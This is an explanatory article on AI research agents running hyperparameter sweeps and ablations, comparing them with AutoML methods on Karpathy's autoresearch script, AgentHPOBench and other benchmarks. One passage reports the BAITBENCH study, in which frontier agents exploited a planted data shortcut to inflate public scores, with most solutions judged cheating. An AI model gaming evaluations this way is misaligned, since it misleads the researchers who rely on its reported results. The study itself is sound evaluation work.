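# Hyperparameter sweeps and ablation studies run by AI research agents

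## What sweeps, ablations and baselines are, and how an AI agent runs them

A hyperparameter sweep is a set of training runs that vary the settings of a machine-learning model to find good settings or measure their effect. An ablation study removes or replaces one part of a method at a time to measure what that part contributes. Both are routine work in which a researcher repeatedly changes something, trains the model and records the score. Researchers now give some of this work to AI agents, which are language models that use tools in a loop. The agents edit code, launch training runs and read the results.

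Much of the recent literature shares one small test bed, which also makes a good running example. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, released it in March 2026. Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, provides a script that trains a small language model (a program that predicts the next piece of a text) for exactly five minutes on a single graphics processor, or GPU. The score at the end is val_bpb, validation bits per byte. It measures how badly the model predicts text that it did not see in training, so lower is better. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026), which builds on Karpathy's script, defines the score in a way that comes to this:

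$$\text{bpb} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2\frac{1}{q_t}$$

The text has $T$ tokens (words or fragments of words), and $q_t$ is the probability the model gave token $t$ after reading everything before it. A token given probability one half adds one bit to the sum, and a token given one quarter adds two. $B$ is the length of the text in bytes. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens keeps scores comparable when an experiment changes how the text is split into tokens.

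A hyperparameter is a setting that someone chooses before training. Training adjusts the model's parameters, about 50 million of them here, but not its hyperparameters. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) automatically extracted 14 hyperparameters from Karpathy's script by collecting every constant that it defines in capital letters at its top level. DEPTH, the number of layers, starts at 8. TOTAL_BATCH_SIZE, the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment of its parameters, starts at 524,288 tokens. MATRIX_LR, one of four learning rates (how far each adjustment moves the parameters), starts at 0.04. The team then set the allowed ranges by hand, for instance 4 to 24 layers. The hyperparameters and their ranges form the search space.

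A trial is one five-minute run with one configuration. Running the script with MATRIX_LR at 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08 is a very small sweep. A complete grid would take too long even for this toy example, because five values for each of 14 hyperparameters make about 6.1 billion trials, which would take about 58,000 years at twelve trials an hour. So a person or a program has to choose which trials to run.

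An ablation could test the short windows in the script's attention layers, the parts of the model that look back over earlier text. By default, three layers with a short window alternate with one that has a long window. To measure what the short windows contribute, the ablation gives every layer a long window, leaves everything else unchanged, and compares val_bpb before and after. But changing the windows also changes the model's speed, so it completes a different number of training steps in its five minutes, and the difference in val_bpb combines both effects.

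The baseline is what a new result has to beat. In this example it is the unmodified script, which scored about 0.991 in the runs of Ferreira and colleagues. Two runs that are identical except for their random numbers get slightly different scores, and this difference is called seed noise. *Agentic Autoresearch for Cell-Edge Power Control* (2026), which applies a loop like Karpathy's to a problem in mobile networks, describes repeating the same run several times to see how much the scores vary, then ignoring any improvement smaller than that variation.

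A silent bug produces wrong results without crashing or showing an error message. For example, if an agent sweeps a learning rate set at the top of a file but a forgotten line further down overwrites it, every trial finishes with about the same score, and the learning rate appears not to matter. Ferreira and colleagues found a similar case when they wanted to include LLAMBO, a published method in which a language model predicts the scores of untried configurations. The version in a public software library differed from the original paper: it reduced scores to a yes-or-no label, picked some settings at random and hid failed trials from the predictor. In that version, 61% of trials ran out of memory, compared with 48% in a faithful rebuild. Whether the differences were a bug or a design choice, anyone who used the library version as a baseline would have reported a number for a somewhat different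 method.

### Three degrees of automation

Ferreira and colleagues ran three different kinds of automation on Karpathy's task, each with 24 hours of GPU time and three random seeds.

The oldest kind is AutoML, in which algorithms choose hyperparameters or models automatically. Most of these algorithms are older than language-model agents. A human fixes the search space and the algorithm proposes values inside it. One standard algorithm, TPE, sorts past trials into good and bad ones and proposes values that are common among the good and rare among the bad. Another, CMA-ES, draws values from a bell-shaped probability distribution over the search space and, after each batch of results, shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the values that scored better. Both algorithms treat the 14 hyperparameters as numbers, with no information about what each one does.

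A language model can propose hyperparameter values within a fixed search space, drawing on background knowledge. Ferreira and colleagues gave a model the ranges, the hardware limits and the history of earlier trials, and it proposed a new set of values. In one trial of a hybrid set-up, CMA-ES proposed a total batch size of 133,143 and the language model changed it to 131,072, a power of two, which suits the way GPUs divide up work. Researchers already use language models this way in ordinary studies. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) tests an extra training phase before the usual one, and uses a language model to propose values for up to eight hyperparameters to minimise val_bpb. The model's prompt includes a warning that trials are few, so each should either beat the best score or teach something specific.

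A code-editing agent works without a predefined search space. It receives the whole training script and may rewrite any of it. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) reproduces edits from one such run. At iteration 14 the agent changed one optimizer value from 0.95 to 0.97, which any AutoML algorithm could have done. At iteration 27 it replaced one type of normalisation layer with another. An AutoML algorithm could have made that change only if a human had listed the option beforehand.

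Commenters on Hacker News disagreed about how much the extra freedom is worth, in a thread that hopechong (2026) opened as *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch*. One argued that a conventional optimizer would have found most of the agent's changes much faster, because nobody needs a language model to find a better batch size. Karpathy partly agreed, saying that without more specific instructions, the agent's default behaviour resembles hyperparameter tuning. But after he told it to look for ideas in a related project, it also wrote new architecture code, and some of that helped. *Insights from Autoresearch for Solar Panel Segmentation* (2026) largely supports the sceptics in its own case, where humans had frozen the architecture. The loop there is close to hyperparameter search, except that nobody has to specify the search space in advance.

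The dispute is open to measurement. *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026) adds a condition in which the agent may change hyperparameters only, and then splits the total gain in two:

$$\text{bpb}_{\text{fixed}} - \text{bpb}_{\text{agent}} = (\text{bpb}_{\text{fixed}} - \text{bpb}_{\text{hp only}}) + (\text{bpb}_{\text{hp only}} - \text{bpb}_{\text{agent}})$$

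The first bracket is the share due to hyperparameters and the second is the share due to architecture. Comparing the hyperparameter-only agent with the free agent is an ablation of the agent's permissions. In an invented example where lower scores are better, the default scores 1.00, the hyperparameter-only agent 0.97 and the free agent 0.98. Tuning then accounts for 150% of the free agent's gain, and letting the agent redesign the model makes the score worse.

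### The keep-or-revert loop

Karpathy's repository has three files that matter. The human writes program.md, a page of plain-language instructions. The agent edits train.py, which holds the model, the optimizer and the training loop. Nobody edits prepare.py, which holds the data preparation and the function that computes val_bpb. Karpathy kept the repository this small so that a person can still read every change the agent makes.

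The README leaves the detailed procedure to program.md. A version of the project for Apple computers has an instruction file, also titled *autoresearch*, that spells out the cycle:

1. The agent opens a fresh branch in git, a system that stores every version of the code, and runs the script unmodified to get the baseline.
2. It edits train.py to try one idea and saves that version.
3. It trains for five minutes, with the output going to a log file so that it does not flood the model's working memory. After ten minutes it kills the run and counts it as a failure.
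4. It reads val_bpb. If the run crashed, it reads the end of the log, attempts a few repairs and otherwise gives up on the idea.
5. It adds a line to a results table: version, score, memory use, a short description, and "keep", "discard" or "crash".
6. It keeps the change or resets the code to the previous version. Then it goes back to step 2, and it does not stop to ask whether it should continue.

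At this pace the agent gets through about twelve trials an hour, or a hundred in a night. (VentureBeat reports 126 in one of Karpathy's own overnight runs.)

*Insights from Autoresearch for Solar Panel Segmentation* formally states the rule for keeping a change. Let $c_t$ be the current script, $\Delta_t$ the proposed edit and $m$ the score, which in that study is better when higher. The edit is kept if $m(c_t + \Delta_t) > m(c_t)$ and discarded otherwise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the loop's success to using a single number that either improved or did not.

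The Apple version also relies on the agent's judgement. It tells the agent to weigh simplicity, so a gain of 0.001 is probably not worth twenty lines of ugly code but is always worth keeping if it comes from deleting code. The agent may even accept a slightly worse score if training became much faster.

The rule is also greedy. It compares each edit with the current best and discards any that doesn't beat it, so an idea that needs two simultaneous changes, or some tuning before it helps, is usually rejected after its first trial. In *Agentic Autoresearch for Cell-Edge Power Control*, the human researchers anticipated this and protected each new type of architecture from reversion for a set number of experiments. *Bilevel Autoresearch* (2026) describes a simpler failure. The most valuable change in its set-up was to shrink the batch size, but the agent habitually tried a larger batch first.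 When that failed, the simple loop kept proposing it, while a version with a supervising outer loop froze the batch size, and neither ever tried a smaller one.

### What the human still decides

*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes its system as running without human intervention "during search". With that qualification, "minimal human direction" means that people make a number of decisions before the first trial, and the agent then picks every trial itself. The earlier decisions differ considerably from one loop to the next.

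| | Karpathy | *Insights from Autoresearch for Solar Panel Segmentation* | *Agentic Autoresearch for Cell-Edge Power Control* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | val_bpb | overlap between predicted and true panel outlines, on 256 validation images | score on a pinned set of simulated cases |
| Length of a trial | 5 minutes | 1 hour | 2,000 training steps, one to two minutes |
| What the agent may change | anything in train.py | training procedure, but not the architecture | anything in train.py, with at most six families of architecture |
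| When a change stays | the score improves | the score improves | the score improves by more than 0.0005 |

The choice of problem also belongs on the list. When Anthropic set teams of agents to work on AI alignment, it picked a problem where success could be measured as a number, and it noted that most alignment research has no such measure.

The time limit is perhaps the decision with the largest hidden effect. *AutoResearch-RL* states as a proposition that, with equal time on identical hardware, a better val_bpb reflects a real difference in capability and not a difference in the number of training steps. The batch-size result in *Bilevel Autoresearch* is hard to reconcile with this, because the smaller batch won on that GPU by fitting more training steps into 300 seconds. That result shows only that the smaller batch was better for a five-minute run on that GPU. Karpathy accepts this narrower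 reading in his README and warns that results from different hardware are not comparable.

*Auto-Research Arena* (2026) varied the time limit per candidate while keeping the total at 20 GPU-hours. Its agents looked for the smallest model that stays under 2.0 bits per byte. With 20 minutes per candidate, the search completed 60 candidates and found a model with 123,272 parameters. With 80 minutes, it completed 15, and the smallest had 11.5 million parameters, though that model also predicted text far better than the target required. Each setting had only one search, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but a gap of nearly a hundredfold is unlikely to be luck alone.

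Someone also has to decide what counts as a fair comparison. *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026) uses a plain AutoML sweep and gives every architecture the same random seed, the same objective and the same five trials per configuration. This treats the architectures equally, but so few trials favour those that work well near their defaults. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* tunes its baseline as well as its new method, which many studies neglect to do. In one of its settings, however, the baseline has four hyperparameters to tune and the standard version of the new method has eight. This is defensible because the extra phase needs its own learning rate, but the decision, which no agent made, can still tilt the result.

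### Good settings and trustworthy numbers

Evaluations of these agents have to establish whether the agent finds good settings, compared with an AutoML algorithm or a human given the same computing time, and whether the improvements it reports are real. If val_bpb falls from 0.991 to 0.975, the model may be better, but the drop could also come from a lucky seed, a silent bug, or a script fitted to the quirks of the validation text. VentureBeat quotes a researcher who raised that last worry with Karpathy, asking whether so many experiments would eventually "spoil" the validation set. The remedy in *Agentic Autoresearch for Cell-Edge Power Control* is to score the winner once more on separate data not used in the search, and to report only that figure.

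Such a second score can be very different from the first. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) put seven frontier agents into a loop much like Karpathy's, with one file to edit and an evaluator that the agents could not modify. They planted a shortcut in the data. In one task, every row carried the label of a person or device, and the same labels appeared in the training data and the public test data. An agent could therefore look up each label's past values instead of predicting anything. This gave an excellent public score but failed on a hidden test with new labels. Across all tasks, language-model judges classed 57.1% of final solutions as this kind of cheating. An explicit warning against such shortcuts lowered the rate by only about six points. The researchers built the tasks around these shortcuts, so the rate does not carry over to ordinary training scripts, which may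 not contain any, but the results show that a read-only evaluator does not prevent this kind of cheating.

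## Controlled comparisons of AutoML algorithms and language-model agents

A fair test of an agent's tuning needs a baseline with the same computing time. AutoML algorithms are the natural choice because researchers understand them well and they take almost no time to pick the next trial. Two studies from 2026 made this comparison and appear to disagree. On Karpathy's training script, a standard algorithm did about as well as the best agents, but across 30 research repositories, the best agent finished far ahead of every standard algorithm. Most of the disagreement comes from how many trials each study allowed and which trial it scored. Both choices affect the algorithms more than the agents because of how the algorithms search.

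### How AutoML algorithms search

Random search draws every hyperparameter at random from its allowed range, trains, records the score and draws again. It learns nothing from earlier trials, but it is harder to beat than it sounds. One draw misses the best 5% of the search space with probability 0.95, so the chance that at least one of 60 draws lands there is

$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.95$$

The number of hyperparameters does not appear in this formula, but it matters in practice because the region worth finding usually shrinks as hyperparameters are added. If a good score on Karpathy's script required each of the 14 hyperparameters to lie in the better half of its range, that region would fill 1/16,384 of the space. A 95% chance of hitting it would take about 49,000 draws, or more than five months at twelve trials an hour.

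TPE, short for tree-structured Parzen estimator, does learn from past trials, by comparing the good ones with the bad. The version in Optuna, a widely used AutoML library, fits one smooth probability distribution, $l(x)$, to the hyperparameter values of the good trials and another, $g(x)$, to those of the bad ones. Then it proposes the value of $x$ with the highest ratio

$$\frac{l(x)}{g(x)}$$

If most good trials have a learning rate near 0.02 and the bad ones are spread evenly over the range, the ratio peaks near 0.02. Optuna's source code defines the good group by default as the best 10% of trials, rounded up, with a maximum of 25, so after 11 trials it contains only two. Because there is so little data at the start, the library picks the first ten trials at random.

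The library's algorithms also ignore failed trials by default. This matters for large models because if a configuration crashes when it runs out of GPU memory, TPE ignores the crash unless the user records it as a very bad score.

CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, draws each configuration $x$ from its bell-shaped distribution like this:

$$x = m + \sigma z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, C)$$

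The mean $m$ is the centre of the search, and the step size $\sigma$ sets how far from it the trials fall. The covariance matrix $C$ sets the shape of the distribution they are drawn from. If good trials tend to combine high learning rates with large batches, $C$ stretches the distribution in that direction. After each round of trials, CMA-ES updates $m$ and $C$ to fit the best ones. It enlarges $\sigma$ when recent moves of the mean pointed the same way and shrinks it when they cancelled out. With 14 hyperparameters, the usual formula gives 11 trials per round, so a run of 300 trials allows only about 27 updates to the 105 separate entries of $C$.

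Successive halving saves time by stopping bad configurations early, not by choosing better ones. Despite the name, a common version keeps the best third each round. It trains 81 random configurations for one minute each, then the best 27 for three minutes, the best 9 for nine, the best 3 for 27 and the last one for 81. Each of the five rounds takes 81 minutes of GPU time, for a total of 405, compared with 6,561 for training all 81 configurations for 81 minutes each. Early scores can mislead, however. A low learning rate often scores poorly after one minute but wins after 81, and by then the algorithm has dropped it. BOHB, a popular method, combines this kind of schedule with a model of good and bad trials, similar to TPE's, that picks the configurations.

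Large comparisons of these algorithms often use stored results, or a fast model that predicts them, because real training would take too much compute. In 2021, Katharina Eggensperger and colleagues published HPOBench, a collection of more than 100 tuning problems, and ran 13 optimizers on them. The algorithms that learn from past trials generally beat random search once they had enough trials, and methods that begin with short, low-compute runs helped most when the total budget was small.

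Differences in accuracy between search algorithms can be small. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues, 2026) compared random search, TPE and Gaussian-process optimization, with 40 trials each on eight small data tables. Gaussian-process optimization predicts the scores of untried configurations and estimates how uncertain those predictions are. Average accuracy was 90.0% for random search, 90.1% for TPE and 89.9% for Gaussian-process optimization.

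All these algorithms rely on a correct script, a metric that measures what the user cares about and a search space that contains good settings. If a bug makes the learning rate irrelevant, TPE will still tune it and return a "best" value. An agent can at least read the code and logs and notice that something is wrong.

### Nine methods on one training script

Researchers first used language models in this field to suggest settings. An early example is AgentHPO, which Siyi Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024. According to *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026), AgentHPO reads a task description, proposes a configuration and refines its proposals from past trials. The paper notes that such systems search by rereading text summaries of earlier trials and lack a calibrated estimate of how good an untried configuration is likely to be.

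Ferreira and colleagues tested the effect of that limitation by comparing nine methods on Karpathy's script. Four were classical: random search, TPE, CMA-ES and SMAC, which predicts scores with an ensemble of decision trees. Four relied on a language model: two versions of LLAMBO, a fixed-space agent that only proposes hyperparameter values, and a code-editing agent. The ninth, Centaur, combines CMA-ES with a language model. All but the code-editing agent searched the same 14 hyperparameters. Each run lasted 24 hours, enough for 288 full trials. Runs with many crashes included more trials because crashed trials end early.

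The first version of the study, from March 2026, ran each method with three seeds and mostly used Qwen3.5, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. Classical algorithms consistently beat the language models within the fixed space, and code editing narrowed the gap but did not close it. Only Centaur did better than the classical methods. Random search, the fixed-space agent and both versions of LLAMBO took the bottom four places.

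In May, Ferreira and colleagues tested more Claude models and added seeds, bringing the total to eight for TPE and for Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6, and to five for most other combinations. The table gives each combination's average best val_bpb and the standard deviation across seeds. For comparison, TPE reached 0.9755 ± 0.0019 and CMA-ES 0.9774 ± 0.0024, from a starting point of about 0.991.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
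|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-space agent | 0.9757 ± 0.0029 | 0.9752 ± 0.0029 | 0.9764 ± 0.0016 |
| Code-editing agent | 0.9753 ± 0.0032 | 0.9790 ± 0.0021 | 0.9800 ± 0.0047 |
| Centaur | 0.9738 ± 0.0013 | 0.9764 ± 0.0006 | 0.9780 ± 0.0028 |

These results do not support the original verdict and are best read as a tie. TPE and the Opus 4.6 code editor differ by 0.0002, while seeds of the same method differ from one another by about ten times as much. The order of the two methods has also reversed since March, partly because TPE's average improved by roughly 0.0004 when it was run with more seeds. With spreads this large, reliably detecting a true difference of 0.001 would take more than a hundred seeds per method, at 24 GPU-hours each.

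The claim that language models cannot tune a fixed list of hyperparameters should also be limited to small open-weight models. With the smallest Qwen model, at 0.8 billion parameters, the fixed-space agent reached only 0.9908, hardly better than the unmodified script, but with either version of Opus it matched TPE.

#### How Centaur divides the work

Centaur, which combines CMA-ES with a language model, has the best average, 0.9738. CMA-ES proposes a configuration for every trial, and the language model may override the proposal on 30% of trials. The model receives the mean, the step size, a summary of the covariance matrix, the five best configurations and the last 20 trials. In one trial that set a new best score, the model switched every attention layer to a short window and raised a learning rate from 0.208 to 0.3. Short windows save memory, a fact that was not available to CMA-ES.

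A one-sided test of Centaur's lead over TPE gives p = 0.055, so two equally good methods would produce a lead at least this large about once in 18 comparisons. The table has nine combinations, and the chance of at least one such result in nine independent tests is about 40%. This combination already led in the first version, which supports Centaur, but the same recipe came out slightly behind TPE with both Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6.

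The evidence for dividing the work between CMA-ES and the model is firmer. Ferreira and colleagues varied the share of trials in which the model overrides CMA-ES, using the two Qwen models and two or three seeds per setting. Shares from 10% to 50% gave averages between 0.974 and 0.977, too close to tell apart. At 80%, the score worsened to 0.985 with the small model and 0.990 with the larger one, so the runs with the larger model lost nearly all the benefit of tuning.

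The language model's individual trials are not clearly better than those from CMA-ES. In one run that the team examined closely, the model proposed 32% of the trials (88 of 275) and produced 25% of the improvements (6 of 24), which made its trials slightly less productive than those from CMA-ES. The model may instead help by making results more consistent between runs. In the three-seed version, the spread between CMA-ES runs fell from 0.0036 to 0.0005 when the language model took part.

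#### Trials that run out of memory

A large share of trials in this study produced no score because the model being trained was too big for the GPU. The code-editing agent's failure rate was 19% with the smallest Qwen model, 12% with the 27-billion-parameter one, 5% with Opus 4.6 and 3% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A light version of Gemini failed in around nine trials out of ten, mostly because it wrote code that crashed. The failure rate of Centaur, the hybrid, stayed between 13% and 20% with every model, which Ferreira and colleagues take as a sign that CMA-ES controls its memory failures.

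They also conclude that avoiding memory failures matters more than exploring widely, but the runs with the smallest model do not fit that conclusion. In those runs, the fixed-space agent ran out of memory in only 16% of trials, against about 60% for the two versions of LLAMBO, but had the worst score of the three. It kept resubmitting nearly the same safe configuration, which avoids most crashes but is unlikely to find a better one. On a scale where each hyperparameter's range has length 1, its trials varied by 0.037 on average, compared with almost 0.3 for LLAMBO.

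These agents were also weaker than those people use in practice. They had no tools, could not look anything up, and answered each prompt once, with either a set of values or a complete new script. In the Claude runs, the team also turned off extended reasoning. All the results come from one script, which is similar in design to many public examples that a language model has probably read. The team has taken its raw logs offline so that future models cannot learn the answers from them.

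### Thirty repositories and five attempts

*AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, July 2026) covers a much wider range of tasks with far fewer trials. It turns 30 machine-learning repositories from GitHub into tuning tasks, including image classification, time-series forecasting, reinforcement learning and language-model training. Each task begins with a fixed baseline run, and the agent then makes five attempts, called interventions. Before each attempt, the agent sees all earlier configurations, scores and logs, and picks new values from a predefined list. It cannot edit code. Each run gets about 10% of the original experiment's training budget.

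The score places the result of the last attempt, $s$, between the baseline $b$ and a published or documented reference result $a$:

$$\text{score} = \min\left\{1,\ \max\left\{-1,\ \frac{s-b}{a-b}\right\}\right\}$$

For metrics where lower is better, the signs flip first. A score of 0 equals the baseline and 1 equals the reference. Scores are limited to between −1 and 1 so that one very bad result can't dominate the average. On a task about estimating a number from face photographs, one agent's second attempt raised the average error from 34.5 to 1,305. Without the limits, that attempt would have scored about −43.

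Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average score, 0.407, followed by GPT-5.5 with 0.305. The best open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.148. The conventional methods scored close to the baseline, with 0.018 for an adapted version of BOHB, −0.034 for random search and −0.113 for TPE. Claude finished above the baseline on 23 of the 30 tasks. Under this scoring rule, a lucky choice of tasks does not explain Claude's lead. When Huai and colleagues resampled the tasks, 95% of Claude's averages fell between 0.264 and 0.541, and 95% of BOHB's between −0.122 and 0.161.

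The smaller gaps in the ranking are less trustworthy, because on some tasks the reference is barely better than the baseline. In a task on classifying DNA sequences, the baseline reaches 0.928 and the reference 0.930. Claude ended at 0.970 and got the full score of 1, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro ended at 0.915 and got −1. A swing from −1 to 1 on one task moves the average over 30 tasks by 0.067. Two such swings would erase Qwen3-32B's lead over BOHB, and about six would erase Claude's. Claude's best category, graph learning, has only two tasks, and its score of 0.877 there reflects accuracy gains of 0.8 and 1.7 percentage points. The commercial models also ran only once each, so the variation in their scores from run to run is unknown.

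The results of one language-model training task are strange. The baseline's loss was 4.34, but all 12 agents had a loss of around 6 after their first attempt, eight of them exactly the same loss, and every agent improved steadily to between 4.3 and 4.5 by the fifth. Such similar results suggest that something other than the agents' choices, perhaps the length of training, changed from one attempt to the next. A single task hardly affects the average, but the pattern would look like successful learning to anyone who saw only the five scores.

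#### Full training budgets and missing feedback

Short runs can favour settings that make a model learn quickly and then stall, so Huai and colleagues repeated the test with full training budgets for three agents. Claude's average rose to 0.472, Qwen3-32B's to 0.191, and that of an agent based on a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 0.018 to 0.151. The agents' gains are therefore not an artefact of short training. But the two open-weight agents beat the baseline on fewer tasks than before, and the full-budget test included no conventional method, so it cannot show whether the agents keep their lead over conventional methods.

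Another experiment tested whether agents use the results of their attempts or rely on prior knowledge of good settings. Qwen3-32B repeated the benchmark with access to the baseline result but not to the outcomes of its own attempts. Its score dropped from 0.148 to 0.052, and the share of tasks on which it beat the baseline fell from 60% to 50%. Feedback therefore seems to account for about two thirds of this agent's gain. However, the drop is only about one and a half times the standard deviation between the agent's seeds, and Qwen3-32B is the only model tested this way. The same test would be useful for Claude, whose larger gain could come from better use of the logs or from better prior knowledge.

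The software around the model also affects scores. Claude's score fell from 0.407 in the benchmark's simpler set-up to 0.332 in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent program, and GPT-5.5's fell by 0.039 in a similar switch.

### Why the two studies disagree

Ferreira's team scored the best trial of each run, while the 30-repository benchmark scores the fifth and last attempt, even if an earlier one was better. Its designers wanted to know whether an agent can keep its gains. But random search draws each trial independently, so its fifth trial is no better on average than its first, and the rule effectively gives it one trial instead of five.

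Huai and colleagues report both versions, and the ranking changes a great deal:

| | Last attempt | Best of five |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.407 | 0.469 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.305 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.175 | 0.316 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.148 | 0.195 |
| BOHB variant | 0.018 | 0.291 |
| Random search | −0.034 | 0.325 |
| TPE | −0.113 | 0.298 |

When scored by its best trial, random search beats 10 of the 12 agents. Its difference from GPT-5.5 is well within the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Only Claude keeps a sizeable lead over random search, and their uncertainty ranges overlap.

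The last-attempt rule can heavily penalize an agent that keeps experimenting after a good result, as it did in a task on classifying scientific papers. The baseline accuracy is 83.5% and the reference 85.1%. In one run, a small Llama model reached 85.0% on its first attempt, for a score of 0.94, but kept experimenting and ended at 81.0%, for a score of −1. Claude started at 82.2%, found a configuration with 85.2% on its third attempt, and submitted it again for the fourth and fifth. Resubmitting was the right strategy for a score that counts the last attempt, but it used two attempts that could have tested other configurations.

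TPE's start-up phase may also have hurt its performance. With Optuna's default of ten random trials, TPE would have been identical to random search for all five attempts. Huai and colleagues avoided this by writing their own version, which chooses at random only until it has two results. Since the baseline run supplies one, only the first attempt should be entirely random. The model still has very little data, since even by the fifth attempt it compares just two good trials with three bad ones.

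Suppose a hyperparameter has four possible values, and both good trials used the first while all three bad trials used the second. With ordinary smoothing and this version's added 15% of random choices, TPE picks the first value about 52% of the time. With six such hyperparameters, it picks the good value for all six 2% of the time. Its last attempt is therefore nearly always a new experiment, which the benchmark scores as if it were TPE's recommendation.

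The best-of-five column is also biased. Some of the variation between trials is noise, so the best score from five different trials is partly luck. This helps methods that try five different configurations more than an agent that resubmits the same one. A cleaner rule would let each method choose a final configuration and then retrain it with a new seed, but neither study did this.

Some agents lose earlier gains. Kimi 2.6 and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 dropped back in the middle of their runs before recovering. The average scores of Claude and GPT-5.5 were highest at the end, but Claude still finished above the baseline on only 23 of the 27 tasks where it had beaten it at some point. In one image-classification task, Claude's accuracy rose from 14% to 48% over the first three attempts, fell to 21% and ended at 38%. A keep-or-revert loop, or any program that saves the best configuration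 so far, prevents this problem without help from the language model.

The remaining possible explanation is the number of trials. An agent can apply what it already knows in five trials, but a statistical method can't learn anything from so few. In 24 hours on Karpathy's script, a method gets around 300 trials, and TPE's ten random ones are a small part of them. Both studies are consistent with a strong agent leading after a handful of trials and a classical algorithm catching up later. But they used different tasks, models and scores, so they can't establish how many trials the algorithm needs to catch up.

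### How much of the early lead comes from the starting point

Rodrigues and colleagues tracked both AutoML algorithms and a language-model agent from the first trial onwards. The task is to choose among four standard types of model and set their hyperparameters for eight small tabular datasets. The language model, Claude Haiku, is given a description of the data, the best configuration so far and the trial history, and proposes one configuration at a time. As in earlier systems of this kind, the designers chose the default starting configuration, a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) with ordinary settings. The table gives the best accuracy so far in cross-validation (repeated tests on held-back parts of the training data), averaged over five seeds per dataset.

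| Trials | 1 | 3 | 5 | 12 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default configuration | 88.7% | 88.7% | 88.7% | 88.7% | 88.7% |
| Language model | 88.7% | 89.0% | 89.0% | 89.1% | |
| Random search | 83.7% | 87.1% | 88.2% | 89.2% | 90.0% |
| TPE | 86.7% | 87.7% | 88.7% | 89.5% | 90.1% |

The language model's first trial used the default configuration, before the model had proposed anything. It scored 88.7%, five points more than random search after one trial. All seven language models that the team tested started from that same score. Over the next 11 trials, the model's own proposals added 0.4 points, but they added nothing on separate test data.

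The team then gave random search the same default as its first trial. The language model's lead shrank to 0.20 points after two trials and was gone after five. After 12 trials, random search was ahead by 0.37 points. Earlier studies that credited language models with a good start had left out this simple control.

One dataset, on recognising vehicles from their silhouettes, accounts for most of the difference on test data. Random search reached 82.4% there, and successive halving reached 79.3% with the computing time of only about six full trials, while the language model stayed at 73.3%, about the same as the default. The language model kept proposing reasonable variations on what it already had, and tripling its budget to 40 trials did not raise its best cross-validation score above 76.1%. The fixed-space agent with the small Qwen model had the same fault on Karpathy's script. On the other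 seven datasets, the language model, TPE and the untouched default were practically indistinguishable, so tuning of any kind helped little.

The result carries over only in part to the 30 repositories. There, every method had access to the baseline result, but random search did not use it and drew from the whole space, while an agent could stay close to a configuration that already worked. Part of the agents' advantage over random search may therefore come from the baseline, as it did on the small tables. The baseline cannot explain the whole advantage, since repeating it scores about 0 and Claude scored 0.407. A useful control would be a random search that changes one or two values of the best configuration so far. The BOHB variant comes closest, since it starts from one of the better earlier trials and changes each value with probability 0.35, but it scored only 0.018 when judged by its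 last attempt and 0.291 when judged by its best.

Rodrigues and colleagues recommend starting with a sensible default and then running a classical search, at least for small tables. When training runs take hours and a user may be able to complete only five, the evidence from the repositories favours a strong agent combined with a rule that keeps the best result.

### Hybrids and newer models

*Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*, from August 2026, also takes Centaur's approach. It gives its agent a statistical model that predicts the score of untried configurations and how uncertain each prediction is. The agent can consult this model before every decision. According to the paper, existing agents such as AgentHPO could add the same component. In principle, the statistical model addresses a weakness of language models in the comparison on Karpathy's script,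 where they had trouble tracking the state of the search over hundreds of trials.

None of the three head-to-head comparisons includes a model from the second half of 2026. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers newer models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which compete to speed up the training of a small language model. But it ranks agents only against other agents, so it does not show how far TPE would have got with the same computing time. A better model may gain little from tuning a fixed list of hyperparameters, since three quite different methods ended within 0.001 of one another on Karpathy's script. Code editing is not limited in this way, because the agent can change parts of the script that are not in any search space.

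## Benchmarks of open-ended machine-learning work

In several benchmarks, an agent gets a goal, some data or code and a time limit, and chooses its own method. Recent agents earn a medal in about three quarters of the competitions in MLE-bench, while an agent in ResearchGym beat the baselines it was given in one of 15 runs. The ResearchGym agent used an older model, but the tasks also differ. A medal requires a good score on a standard kind of problem, whereas ResearchGym requires a method better than strong published ones. Routine sweeps are more like the MLE-bench tasks.

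### RE-Bench

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, released RE-Bench in November 2024. The benchmark has seven environments, each with a research-engineering problem, starting code and a way to score the result. For comparison, 61 human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts.

The raw scores come in different units, such as seconds or loss, so METR puts them on a common scale:

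$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{s - s_{\text{start}}}{s_{\text{ref}} - s_{\text{start}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{start}}$ is the score of the starting code and $s_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a strong solution METR prepared in advance. A participant gets 0 for making no progress and 1 for matching the prepared solution. AgentHPOBench, the benchmark of 30 repositories, uses almost the same scale but caps it at 1.

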